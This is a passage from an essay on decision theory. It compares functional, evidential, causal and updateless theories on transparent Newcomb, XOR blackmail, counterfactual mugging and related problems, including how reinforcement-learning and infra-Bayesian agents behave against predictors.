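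An updating evidential agent goes wrong in both problems because of what it observes. Seeing the million in box B removes the evidential connection between its act and the money, while receiving the letter creates a connection between the householder's policy and termites that did not exist before. An updateless evidential agent avoids both mistakes by comparing policies before the observation. With a 1% chance of termites, a policy of paying is worth −$10,990 and a policy of refusing is worth −$10,000, so an updateless householder refuses.

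Causal agents refuse without being updateless. After reading the letter, they assign the same probability to having termites whether they suppose that they pay or refuse, and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent refuses for a different reason. She imagines that if her function returned "pay", the predictor would have foreseen this and sent the letter only if the house was sound. Her chance of having termites would still be 1%, so she too compares −$10,990 for paying with −$10,000 for refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the causal agent, by contrast, imagines an infallible predictor making a mistake.

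It seems that a functional agent should refuse even if it updates, since the termites don't depend on anyone's decision function. A recomputed-box agent does refuse. It uses the letter to revise its probability of termites, and then keeps that probability the same whichever output it supposes, so paying can only lose it money. (If it is already certain that it will refuse, the letter proves that it has termites, and the two outputs tie. In that case it has no reason to change its mind.)

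A fixed-box agent pays, however. It supposes that its function returns "pay" and then discards every possibility in which no letter arrives, which leaves only sound houses. When it supposes "refuse", the same step leaves only infested ones. It therefore compares −$1,000 with −$1,000,000, just as an evidential agent does.

This creates a problem for the classification by MacDermott and colleagues. They say that updating FDT and updating EDT intuitively disagree about XOR blackmail, which implies that updating FDT refuses. But their formula for updating FDT applies the intervention first and then conditions on the observation, as a fixed-box agent does, so taken literally it recommends paying. An agent could two-box on the visible million and still refuse the blackmailer if it first learned what it could from its observation, and then held fixed both the observation and everything that doesn't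 depend on its output. They may have had this kind of agent in mind, but their formula doesn't describe it.

### The six theories on five problems

MacDermott and colleagues give verdicts for their six theories on the opaque box, the visible box and the twin prisoner's dilemma. The table here adds counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and a row for recomputed-box updating. Entries in italics are not from their table.

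| Theory | Opaque box | Visible full box | Twin | Omega's request | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate | *Refuse* | *Pay* |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect | *Refuse* | *Refuse* |
| Updating FDT (fixed-box) | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate | *Refuse* | *Pay* |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate | *Pay* | *Refuse* |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect | *Pay* | *Refuse* |
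| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate | *Pay* | *Refuse* |
| *Recomputed-box updating* | *One-box* | *One-box* | *Cooperate* | *Refuse* | *Refuse* |

Two entries depend on assumptions. Updateless CDT pays Omega only if Omega examines the agent's own policy instead of a separate copy of its code. A recomputed-box agent one-boxes after seeing the million only if it wasn't almost certain beforehand that it would two-box.

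The six theories split the same way on the visible box and Omega's request: updating theories two-box and refuse Omega, while updateless theories one-box and pay. The recomputed-box agent breaks this pattern because it one-boxes but refuses Omega. Apart from Omega's request, it makes the same choice as FDT on every problem in the table. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updatelessness explains one-boxing when the box's contents are visible, which is a natural conclusion when comparing only the six theories.

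FDT and updateless EDT make the same choice on all five problems. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and that the two differ only on problems that philosophers think may not be well-defined. Updateless EDT is also easier to apply, since an agent can learn correlations from observation. The twin problem shows that an agent needs to consider some kind of dependence beyond physical causation, but none of the five shows that this dependence has to be logical.

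### Garrabrant's three distinctions

Scott Garrabrant, who took part in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, classifies decision theories by whether the agent regards itself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, and whether it updates, which gives eight combinations. MacDermott and colleagues get six theories because they think the first distinction makes no difference to an evidential agent. Evidence about what the agent does here and now is also evidence about what similar agents do in similar situations, and vice versa.

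Garrabrant considers FDT mainly an answer to the first question, namely that an agent should identify with its algorithm. On this reading, an FDT agent could either update on what it sees or not. Rob Bensinger, who published the exchange, says that Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to be updateless but wanted to leave room for an evidential version. The participants therefore used one name for different theories, which may explain some of the disagreement about why FDT one-boxes.

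Demski thinks that Garrabrant's first question conflates two ideas. An agent may see itself as controlling one physical body, the actions of all its instances, or a policy. He suggests that someone who accepts control over all instances but thinks only about actions might get Newcomb's problem right and then be confused by the transparent version, where the predictor responds to a policy. With three answers to the first question, there are twelve positions.

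Demski thinks timeless decision theory (TDT) included both control over instances and control over policies, but still updated. He calls updating FDT "basically TDT", which gives updating FDT a predecessor that MacDermott and colleagues didn't count. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case that separates updating agents that evaluate policies from updateless ones, Demski answered with counterfactual mugging, not the transparent Newcomb problem. His answer fits the recomputed-box agent, which one-boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem but keeps its $100 in counterfactual mugging.

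### When dependence is enough without updatelessness

An updating agent can rely on logical dependence if its payoff still varies with its output after it has fully updated on its observation. What depends on its output is something it hasn't seen in the opaque-box and twin problems, and something it has seen in the visible-box problem. Omega's coin doesn't depend on the agent at all, so after tails there is nothing left for the agent's output to improve.

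The relevant fact is therefore how the million got into the box, not whether the agent can see it. Suppose that a 99% accurate predictor tosses a fair coin and announces the result. On tails, it fills box B whatever the agent would do. On heads, it fills the box only if it predicts that the agent would one-box after hearing "tails" and seeing the million. The coin lands tails, and the agent sees the million.

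This is counterfactual mugging with boxes. A recomputed-box agent knows that the million would be there whatever its function returned, so it takes both boxes. An FDT agent leaves the thousand, because one-boxing after tails is worth $995,500 as a policy and two-boxing is worth $506,000. (Both figures assume that the agent takes both boxes after heads.)

If the predictor keeps the coin covered, a recomputed-box agent with ordinary doubts about itself will one-box. It sees the million but doesn't know whether the money depends on what its function returns, and even a small chance that it does outweighs the extra thousand. Such agents then earn $995,005 on average, compared with $506,000 if they learn how the coin landed. Before the toss, such an agent would pay a great deal not to find out, while an FDT agent would have no need to.

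## Agents that learn the problem from repeated play

An agent that doesn't know the predictor's rule might try to work it out by playing many rounds and recording what it sees, does and earns. Its own policy limits what it can learn, because the policy affects how often box B is full. With a 99% accurate predictor, the agent finds the box full this often:

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
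|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Conformist | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Rebel | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Two-box whatever it sees | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An agent that always one-boxes could play a million rounds without learning which rule it faces, and so could an agent that always two-boxes. Under the empty-box rule, the one-boxer would earn $990 less per round than it would with the rebel's policy. An agent could usually identify the rule by playing one round as a conformist and one as a rebel, provided that it adopts each policy before the predictor examines it.

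Experimenting with single acts is less useful. Under the full-box rule, an agent that habitually two-boxes might see a full box about once in 100 rounds. If it one-boxes on one of those occasions, it gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000, so one-boxing appears to lose $1,000. To discover the advantage of one-boxing, the agent would have to change its policy before the next prediction and notice that full boxes become common. If the predictor never errs, the habitual two-boxer never sees a full box, because the predictor leaves the box empty for any agent that would two-box on seeing it full.

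### Conditioning on one act or on a whole policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, ask how an agent should plan a series of acts when its own behavior is evidence about the world. Their agents start with an accurate model of the environment, so they plan but don't learn. Evidential decision theory has two versions in this setting. An action-evidential agent conditions only on the act it is about to take, while a policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything it plans to do afterwards.

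In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. The predictor is 99% accurate about the final act, and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. There are six policies:

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
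| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The two evidential agents differ in the first row. Looking is no evidence about what is in the box, so the action-evidential agent puts the probability of a full box at 50%. The policy-evidential agent also treats its plan to one-box afterwards as evidence, which raises the probability to 99%.

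The last two rows show the rebel and the conformist. This predictor foresees the agent's final choice, as under the simple rule, so neither plan is evidence about what the box contains.

Looking and then one-boxing is as good as not looking by the policy-evidential figures. But Everitt and colleagues only let an agent adopt a plan that it will still prefer at every later step, and once the policy-evidential agent saw the million, it would two-box like any other updating evidential agent. It therefore refuses to look, and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking, because it expects to two-box if it looks and takes this as evidence that the box is empty. The action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000.

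This fits MacDermott and colleagues' point that an agent must also stop conditioning on what it sees.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a causal agent gains nothing by considering its whole policy instead of its next act. This is consistent with the finding that updateless CDT one-boxes, because the two results concern different interventions. Their causal agent evaluates setting its future acts one by one, after the predictor has filled the box, whereas an updateless CDT agent evaluates changing the rule that the predictor examined.

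### What value-based learners settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that learn from their rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the agent's situation and its act. In their environments, it can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. They give the example of a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so careful driving looks safe and adds little time. But once drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

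A value-based learner estimates how much each act is worth in each situation, and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every act, its estimates become accurate, and its policy converges, then the policy it converges to must be "strongly ratifiable", meaning that it selects only acts that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of the opaque problem, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing under any fixed policy, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It yields 5 a round, while always one-boxing would yield 10.

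They don't discuss a visible box, but their framework can represent the problem because it allows the policy to influence which situation the agent reaches. The predictor first examines the policy and fills the box or leaves it empty. The agent then sees the box and chooses, and at that point its reward depends only on what is in the box and what it takes. The learner has to try each act only once with a full box and once with an empty one to find that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases. It therefore learns to two-box whatever it sees, and earns an average of $11,000 a round under all three filling rules.

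With a visible box, this learner settles on a policy. Each of its estimates is accurate and stable, but none reflects how the agent's responses affect the number of full boxes it sees. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities at random with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated act can't do that, so it never settles.

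A learner that stops experimenting might still one-box. It only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it actually takes are equally good, and any policy without randomness meets that. An agent that has never two-boxed in front of a full box could therefore keep one-boxing indefinitely, but two-boxing once as an experiment might stop it from winning the million in later rounds.

Other learners assign values directly to policies. Bell and colleagues cite work by Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018) in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In the transparent problem, such a learner could try each of the four policies and compare their average earnings. Under the full-box rule, it would soon find that one-boxing on a full box earns at least $979,000 more per round than two-boxing on one. It wouldn't need a concept of logical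 dependence, and it would be updateless in practice, because its averages include rounds in which it saw an empty box.

It would be much slower to learn what to do with an empty box. The conformist earns only $10 a round more than the agent that always one-boxes, and each agent's payoff has a standard deviation of about $99,500 per round. After roughly 200 million rounds with each policy, the $10 advantage would still be no larger than the typical chance difference between the two averages. A value-based learner learns the right act as soon as it has tried both acts on an empty box.

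### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a modification of Bayesian decision theory, for agents whose hypotheses may not include an exact description of the world. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), they also had in mind environments that can simulate what an agent will do later and treat the agent better or worse now as a result.

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and averages over them, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and choose the policy that does best in the worst case among them. When ordinary conditioning would discard the possibilities that an observation rules out, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps their expected value as a fixed amount added to its later calculations (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical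 RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

In the transparent problem with a 99% accurate predictor and the full-box rule, the conformist's $990,010 consists of $990,000 from rounds with a full box and $10 from rounds with an empty one. The always-two-boxer's $11,000 consists of $10,010 and $990. If an agent that sees the million still counts the $10 and the $990, it still compares $990,010 with $11,000. Conditioning would instead drop those amounts and divide each policy's full-box amount by that policy's chance of a full box, giving $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Infra-Bayesian updating also involves rescaling, but the ranking stays the same as long as the agent rescales every policy's total in the same way. Such an agent updates in a technical sense but chooses as an updateless agent would.

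### Predictions that the agent's behavior never contradicts

A 2025 essay, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, applies the theory to repeated play against a perfect predictor. The agent treats the predictor's expectation about its policy as completely unknown and works out what would follow from carrying out its policy under each possible prediction. If one of its acts would contradict the prediction, the agent treats that case as a logical contradiction and assigns it no loss. Such a case can't be the worst one, so the agent in effect values a policy by its worst outcome among the predictions its behavior wouldn't contradict.

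In the table below, the first figure in each pair is what the policy earns per round, and the second is the value the agent assigns to it for a single round. The essay analyses the full-box and empty-box rules, and the figures for the both-cases rule come from applying the same method.

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 / $0 | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 / $0 |
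| Conformist | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $1,000 / $1,000 | $1,000 / $1,000 |
| Rebel | $0 / $0 | $1,001,000 / $1,001,000 | $0 / $0 |
| Two-box whatever it sees | $1,000 / $1,000 | $1,000 / $1,000 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

Under the empty-box rule, the agent values every policy correctly and chooses the rebel's. If the predictor expected it to two-box on an empty box, the box would be empty, and the agent would contradict the prediction by one-boxing. It can therefore ignore that possibility. (For the same reason, it would take Left in MacAskill's Bomb if the predictor were perfect.)

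Under the full-box rule, the agent undervalues the conformist's policy. If the predictor expects the conformist to two-box whatever it sees, the box is empty and the conformist takes the $1,000. The prediction is wrong about what the conformist would do with a full box, but the conformist never sees one, so nothing it does contradicts the prediction. The agent therefore values the conformist's policy at $1,000, the same as always two-boxing, and has no reason to prefer either, although the conformist really earns $999,000 more.

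The both-cases rule has a worse result. An agent that always one-boxes can't rule out that the predictor will mistake it for a rebel and leave the box empty, in which case it would get nothing. It therefore prefers to two-box when the box is empty, so it never gets the million.

### Pseudocausality

The essay calls the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if there is a best policy such that an agent following any worse policy will sometimes do something the best policy wouldn't do in the same situation.

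The empty-box rule satisfies this condition. The rebel's policy is best, and each of the other three leads the agent to do something a rebel wouldn't, either two-boxing on an empty box or one-boxing on a full one. The full-box rule fails because an agent that always two-boxes sees only empty boxes and two-boxes on them, as a conformist would. The both-cases rule fails because a rebel sees only empty boxes and leaves the $1,000, as an agent that always one-boxes would.

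The essay shows that when a problem satisfies pseudocausality, an infra-Bayesian agent with the right model does as well as possible in the long run, as it gives increasing weight to later rounds. The agent rejects the blackmailer in the termite problem and pays in counterfactual mugging, and both problems satisfy the condition. The essay describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to FDT that, unlike FDT, is defined precisely enough to run as code in a learning agent.

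### How accidents help the agent

The trouble with the full-box rule disappears if the predictor sometimes fills the box by accident. In the essay's noisy version, an agent that would two-box on a full box still finds the million there with a small probability ε. Suppose ε is 1% and the predictor wrongly expects a conformist to two-box. In each round there is a 1% chance that the box is full anyway, in which case the conformist one-boxes and contradicts the prediction. The chance of getting through 100 rounds without such a contradiction is 37%.

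In a single round, the agent still values the conformist's policy and always two-boxing equally, at $11,000. The values separate as soon as it plans for two rounds:

| Rounds planned for | Conformist, value per round | Two-box whatever it sees, value per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | $964,000 | $11,000 |

(These figures come from applying the essay's loss formulas and converting the results to dollars.) With enough rounds, the conformist's value approaches $1,000,000. A rare full box therefore affects this agent differently from a value-based learner, which learns from it only that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

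If accidents can also leave the box empty when it should be full, an agent will eventually see both full and empty boxes, whatever its policy. Any difference between two policies will then eventually show up in the agent's choices, so pseudocausality holds under all three filling rules. The usual 99% accurate predictor satisfies this condition if it knows the agent's policy and its errors occur only at the step of filling the box.

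These results assume that the agent's hypotheses already include a predictor that follows the relevant rule. In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, and tested it on Newcomb's problem with a transparent box holding $1 and an opaque box holding $10 or nothing. The agent followed the best policy, one-boxing whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. But its programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn about the problem.

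## Whether one-boxing is rational once the money is visible

Under the full-box rule, an agent that would leave the thousand on seeing the million expects $990,010, and an agent that would take both boxes expects $11,000. Causal theorists accept these figures but deny that they make it rational to leave the thousand when the million is in view. Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments that it is rational, based on commitments, the value of information, and how rich one-boxers become.

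### Acting as if committed

Suppose that before the predictor examines an agent, the agent learns about the game and is offered a device that will stop it from taking box A if box B is full. Causal and evidential agents both want the device and should pay up to $979,010 for it, the difference between their expected payoffs with and without it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent that reliably leaves the thousand without the device gets the same million and saves the price of the device.

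A causal agent stops wanting the device once the predictor has set up the boxes, because from then on being bound can only lose the agent $1,000. An evidential agent still wants the device until it looks, because agreeing to be bound is evidence that the box is full. A causal agent that first hears of the game after the boxes are set up would therefore never pay for the device, so the argument has to appeal to what that agent would have wanted if it had known earlier.

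The main objection to one-boxing is the one Parfit raised about the hitchhiker, that an act is not necessarily rational just because it was good to commit to it beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as causal decision theorists who accept this.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz distinguishes binding from deciding. An agent that binds itself turns its later self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without deliberating. Schwarz has some sympathy with the idea that ideally rational agents would have this ability. Such an agent would one-box, but he wouldn't call that a rational decision, because the agent decides nothing when it stands in front of the boxes. An agent that hasn't bound itself still has to decide, and the fact that it would have liked to bind itself doesn't obviously give it a reason to leave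 the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible. This has some force, but such a theory could still be correct. If an eccentric paid a fortune to anyone who believed that seven is an even number, it would be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false. Two-boxers think that just as we judge a belief by whether it is true, we should judge an act by what it brings about, regardless of what the disposition behind it earns. One-boxers think that once we know which way of choosing earns the most, there is no further standard for judging the act. The argument from commitment brings out this disagreement but doesn't settle it.

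It also needs an extension for agents that get no warning. They would have to bind themselves in advance to one-box in any such problem they might meet. According to Schwarz, Spohn recommends this. Schwarz doubts that it would benefit agents, because they might meet other predictors with other rules.

### Paying not to look

An evidential agent can also get the million by wearing a blindfold. It expects $990,000 if it doesn't look and $11,000 if it does, so it should pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. The device is worth $10 more, because a blindfolded agent leaves the thousand behind even when the predictor has left box B empty by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent can expect to be worse off for learning the truth. They say that FDT agents never assign a negative value to information.

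The blindfold's price assumes that the predictor foresees the agent's final choice, blindfolded or not. A blindfold doesn't change what an evidential agent would do on seeing the million, so under the full-box rule box B is almost certainly empty and the blindfold is worthless.

A functional agent, on the other hand, should pay up to $990 for the blindfold under the full-box rule. It would one-box on seeing a full box, so the predictor fills box B 99% of the time. The prediction doesn't depend on what the agent would do blindfolded, so the agent can then take both boxes without making box B less likely to be full. It expects $991,000 with the blindfold and $990,010 without it.

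Yudkowsky and Soares reason that an agent can disregard information it would rather not have. That doesn't work here, because the predictor leaves the box empty for an agent that would take both boxes after seeing the million. The sum is small next to $979,000, but it is an exception to their claim about FDT.

A causal agent would not pay for a blindfold under either rule, because it takes both boxes whether or not it can see what is in them. The argument from information therefore gives causal theorists no reason to one-box, and at most counts against EDT.

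*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) considers a version of the case in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1, and the predictor foresees the final choice. An evidential agent pays. Isaacs and Levinstein think this may be troublesome, but they doubt that it counts heavily against evidential decision theory even here. Paying stops the agent from later making a choice that it now regards as a mistake, and the agent has no way to commit itself for free.

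They think EDT goes wrong in another case, which they call Torture. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, John sees two flashes of light. Each flash is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% probability if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. The kidnappers then erase his memory, so he never knows which flash he is seeing. He is certain that he would make the same choice each time.

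Imagine 1,000 prisoners who always pay on seeing red and 1,000 who never do. The kidnappers torture about 500 in each group. The prisoners who never pay see about 1,000 red flashes between them, and 900 of those flashes appear to someone who will be tortured. The prisoners who always pay see about 1,090 red flashes, 945 of them before torture. For a prisoner looking at a red light, the chance of torture is therefore 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does. An evidential agent pays for the better news, although paying has saved nobody. (Isaacs and Levinstein reach the 86.7% with a version in which one flash is bright and the other dim, so that the result doesn't depend on disputed views about how John should reason about where he is in time.)

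Causal and functional agents keep their dollar, since nothing they do affects the coin. An updateless evidential agent also keeps it, because before the first flash the chance of torture is 50% whether its policy is to pay or not. It also gains nothing from the blindfold when the predictor foresees its final choice, because it would one-box without it. Neither case is embarrassing for a causal theorist, but an evidential theorist who finds both embarrassing can answer them by giving up updating, and will then one-box even when the million is visible.

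### The wealth of one-boxers

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their third argument, that one-boxers get rich, gives the other two their force. They think anyone, whatever theory they held themselves, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They also say it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children learned the correct theory and did worse as a result.

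Gibbard and Harper gave the standard reply in 1978. If a predictor rewards people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will be richer, but that doesn't count against those who choose rationally from the options they have. Isaacs and Levinstein make the causal theorist's point by comparing people who walk into the same kind of room. Whether the room holds only a thousand dollars or a million and a thousand, those who take both boxes do better. One-boxers tend to walk into better rooms, but people already inside a room can't choose which room it is, and when the box is transparent, they even know which one they are in.

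Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could reward a bad rule, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they reply that we know the alphabetical rule is bad because it does badly almost everywhere else, and that calling one-boxing irrational in the same way assumes what the causal theorist has to prove. They also say that the predictor fills the box for anyone who will predictably leave the thousand, however they reason, and that even a causal theorist could do that.

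The first point is right, but it applies to both sides. Someone who says "the predictor rewards irrationality" assumes that one-boxing is irrational, and someone who says "one-boxers are rich, so they chose well" assumes that the money a disposition earns measures the rationality of each act it produces.

An evidential theorist can't easily use the argument from wealth, because evidential agents stay poor when box B is transparent. In 2008, Arntzenius described a bet that also makes them poor, even though no one rewards or punishes anything. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a reliable oracle tells it whether it will win.

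If the oracle says the agent will win its bet, betting on the Red Sox pays $2 instead of $1. If it says the agent will lose, betting on the Red Sox costs $1 instead of $2. So the evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, and loses 70 cents a game on average. Someone who ignored the oracle and always bet on the Yankees would gain 70 cents a game on average. As with the transparent box, the agent learns something true, updates on it, and does worse than if it had kept to the best policy. But the result of the baseball game doesn't depend on the agent, so the agent can't complain that the setup punishes agents like it.

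Isaacs and Levinstein find the example less convincing, partly because predictions about whether a bet will win are odd and the agent loses only in the long run. They think Torture is a clearer case of the argument from wealth counting against EDT, because prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't and end up a dollar or two poorer.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz tests the argument from wealth with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem. She left the opaque box empty if she concluded that the agent would one-box there, and put in $1 million if she concluded that it would two-box.

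Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including functional agents, and Schwarz agrees that they would. But if the demon is right about them, agents that one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and agents that two-box in it leave with $1,001,000. With a demon that is 99% accurate, the expected payoffs are:

| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
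|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $991,000 |

The reply that predictors respond to acts and not to reasons doesn't help FDT here, because the demon, like the original predictor, responds only to a predicted act. She doesn't care why an agent would one-box in Newcomb's problem or which theory it follows. If responding only to acts makes the original problem fair, then Newcomb's Revenge is fair too, so FDT loses in a fair problem.

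Yudkowsky and Soares also require, however, that the problem be fair, meaning that the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. They concede that someone can design a problem to punish rational behavior in a different problem. One of their examples is a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They exclude such cases because someone could design one against any theory.

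The second condition does separate the two problems, because one of the options in Newcomb's problem is the act that the predictor rewards, while neither option in Newcomb's Revenge has anything to do with the million. But a causal theorist will say that neither option in Newcomb's problem has anything to do with the million either, because the box is already full or empty. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that every party can define fairness to suit itself. A causal theorist will call the ordinary problem unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent doesn't control. An evidential theorist will count whatever the act is evidence for. Schwarz sees no neutral standard on which FDT does best in all fair problems.

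The transparent box makes the condition harder to apply. Under the full-box rule, an agent finds box B empty because of what it would have done if it had seen the box full. If "the dilemma at hand" is the choice the agent faces on seeing an empty box, then its outcome depends on its behavior in another dilemma, and the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. To call the problem fair, they have to count the full box and the empty box as two branches of one dilemma. That seems natural enough, since one predictor sets up both branches and the agent can know about both in advance.

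But then Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge could also be branches of one dilemma. Suppose the agent knows that a fair coin decides which one it will face. One-boxing in the Newcomb branch earns $990,000 if the coin selects that branch and $11,000 if it selects the other, an average of $500,500. Two-boxing in the Newcomb branch earns an average of $501,000. A functional agent that knows about the coin therefore two-boxes in both branches, and does as well as any agent can.

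So Newcomb's Revenge defeats an agent that committed to one-boxing on the assumption that it would meet only the ordinary predictor, but not an FDT agent that has taken both predictors into account. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem gains the agent $979,000 there and costs it $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, so it is the better policy if the agent is more than about 1.001 times as likely to meet the ordinary predictor as the vengeful one.

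Schwarz says that without further information about the world, nobody knows whether people are more likely to be rewarded or punished for being disposed to one-box. A commenter on his essay disagrees, arguing that people often judge someone's character before trusting them with something valuable, and that this resembles Newcomb's problem. Hardly anyone, the commenter adds, punishes the trustworthy for how they would behave elsewhere. The commenter is surely right about ordinary life, but this supports paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker more than it supports leaving a visible thousand dollars in a box, because real people who trust others are rarely 99% accurate and usually care about things besides the money.

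If Schwarz had to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin and could be too proud to pay a blackmailer. It would still take both boxes even when it can see the million, but Schwarz thinks this situation almost never arises.

### Whose earnings to count

Even without a vengeful demon, whether one-boxers do better depends on which agents we compare. Schwarz accepts that, on average across a population, purely selfish FDT agents often earn more than purely selfish CDT agents. But he prefers to compare how well each theory does in a given decision problem, however the agent came to face it. Among agents looking at a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. He admits that he can't prove this is the right comparison.

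*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* in effect makes the opposite choice with its population-wide measure, which therefore favours FDT in the transparent problem. If everyone faced Newcomb's Revenge, the same measure would favour teaching people to two-box in Newcomb's problem. The measure is a clear way to decide which theory to teach, but a causal theorist can use it for that and still deny that it shows what someone in front of a full box should do.

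It is harder to say who counts as a winner in Procreation, another of Schwarz's cases. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born. So FDT recommends having children, and he is miserable. An agent who follows causal decision theory in the same position takes his own existence as given, has no children, and lives well.

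Procreation resembles the transparent problem, with the man's existence in place of the million. He can see that he exists, just as the agent can see that the box is full, and under FDT he should choose as if his existence were still undecided. But the agents who lose by two-boxing in the transparent problem still exist and get $1,000 each, while the people who lose in Procreation, because their fathers decided against children, never exist. If we compare only people who exist, causal agents do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count people who might have existed, and someone could reasonably count every agent in the transparent problem without counting people who never exist.

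### What would happen if the agent took both

Advocates of FDT often deny that one-boxing passes up a guaranteed thousand dollars. On their view, an agent that sees the million cannot get $1,001,000, because if it took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen this and left box B empty.

Schwarz objects that this isn't what the words mean. He considers an agent facing an ordinary empty box, where nothing the agent does will affect what is inside. When asked what would happen if the agent took only that box, the natural answer in English is that the agent would get an empty box. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, people can also hear the question in a way that lets the past vary with the choice, but the ordinary reading remains available. How much one-boxers earn is irrelevant to what an English sentence means.

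Schwarz also points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act by looking only at situations in which nobody performs it, and the transparent problem comes close to this. When a functional agent considers taking both boxes on seeing the million, 99% of the weight in its calculation falls on cases where box B is empty, so in those cases it never gets to act on seeing a full box. Schwarz advises defenders of FDT to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent took both boxes, and to say instead that an agent ought to suppose that FDT recommends taking both and then consider what would follow. This seems good advice, because it removes an implausible claim about English and makes clear that the real question is why an agent should choose by that supposition.

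The intuition behind FDT is clearest if we separate the cases where the predictor was right, which have nearly all the probability, from the cases where it was wrong. If the predictor was right, no agent that sees a full box takes both boxes, so an agent can leave with $1,001,000 only if the predictor was wrong. An advocate of FDT says that when an option contradicts a correct prediction, the agent should consider what the predictor does to agents that choose that option, which is to give them an empty box. A two-boxer replies that the agent can see that the box is full and doesn't need to infer its contents from the predictor's rule. If the agent takes both boxes, it will simply have learned that the predictor was wrong.

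The causal intuition for two-boxing is strongest in a story from Drescher's *Good and Real*, which works even when box B is opaque. A friend who can see into the box will advise the agent to take both boxes, whatever is inside. The agent knows this before asking, so it seems perverse to want the friend's good opinion and then take one box. Someone who one-boxes in the opaque problem has already decided to act against the advice of a better-informed friend, and seeing the money adds little to that. The story is awkward for people who one-box when the box is opaque and two-box when it is transparent, although a defender of EDT can justify the switch by arguing that advice should depend on what the agent itself knows.

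### Keeping the same preferences

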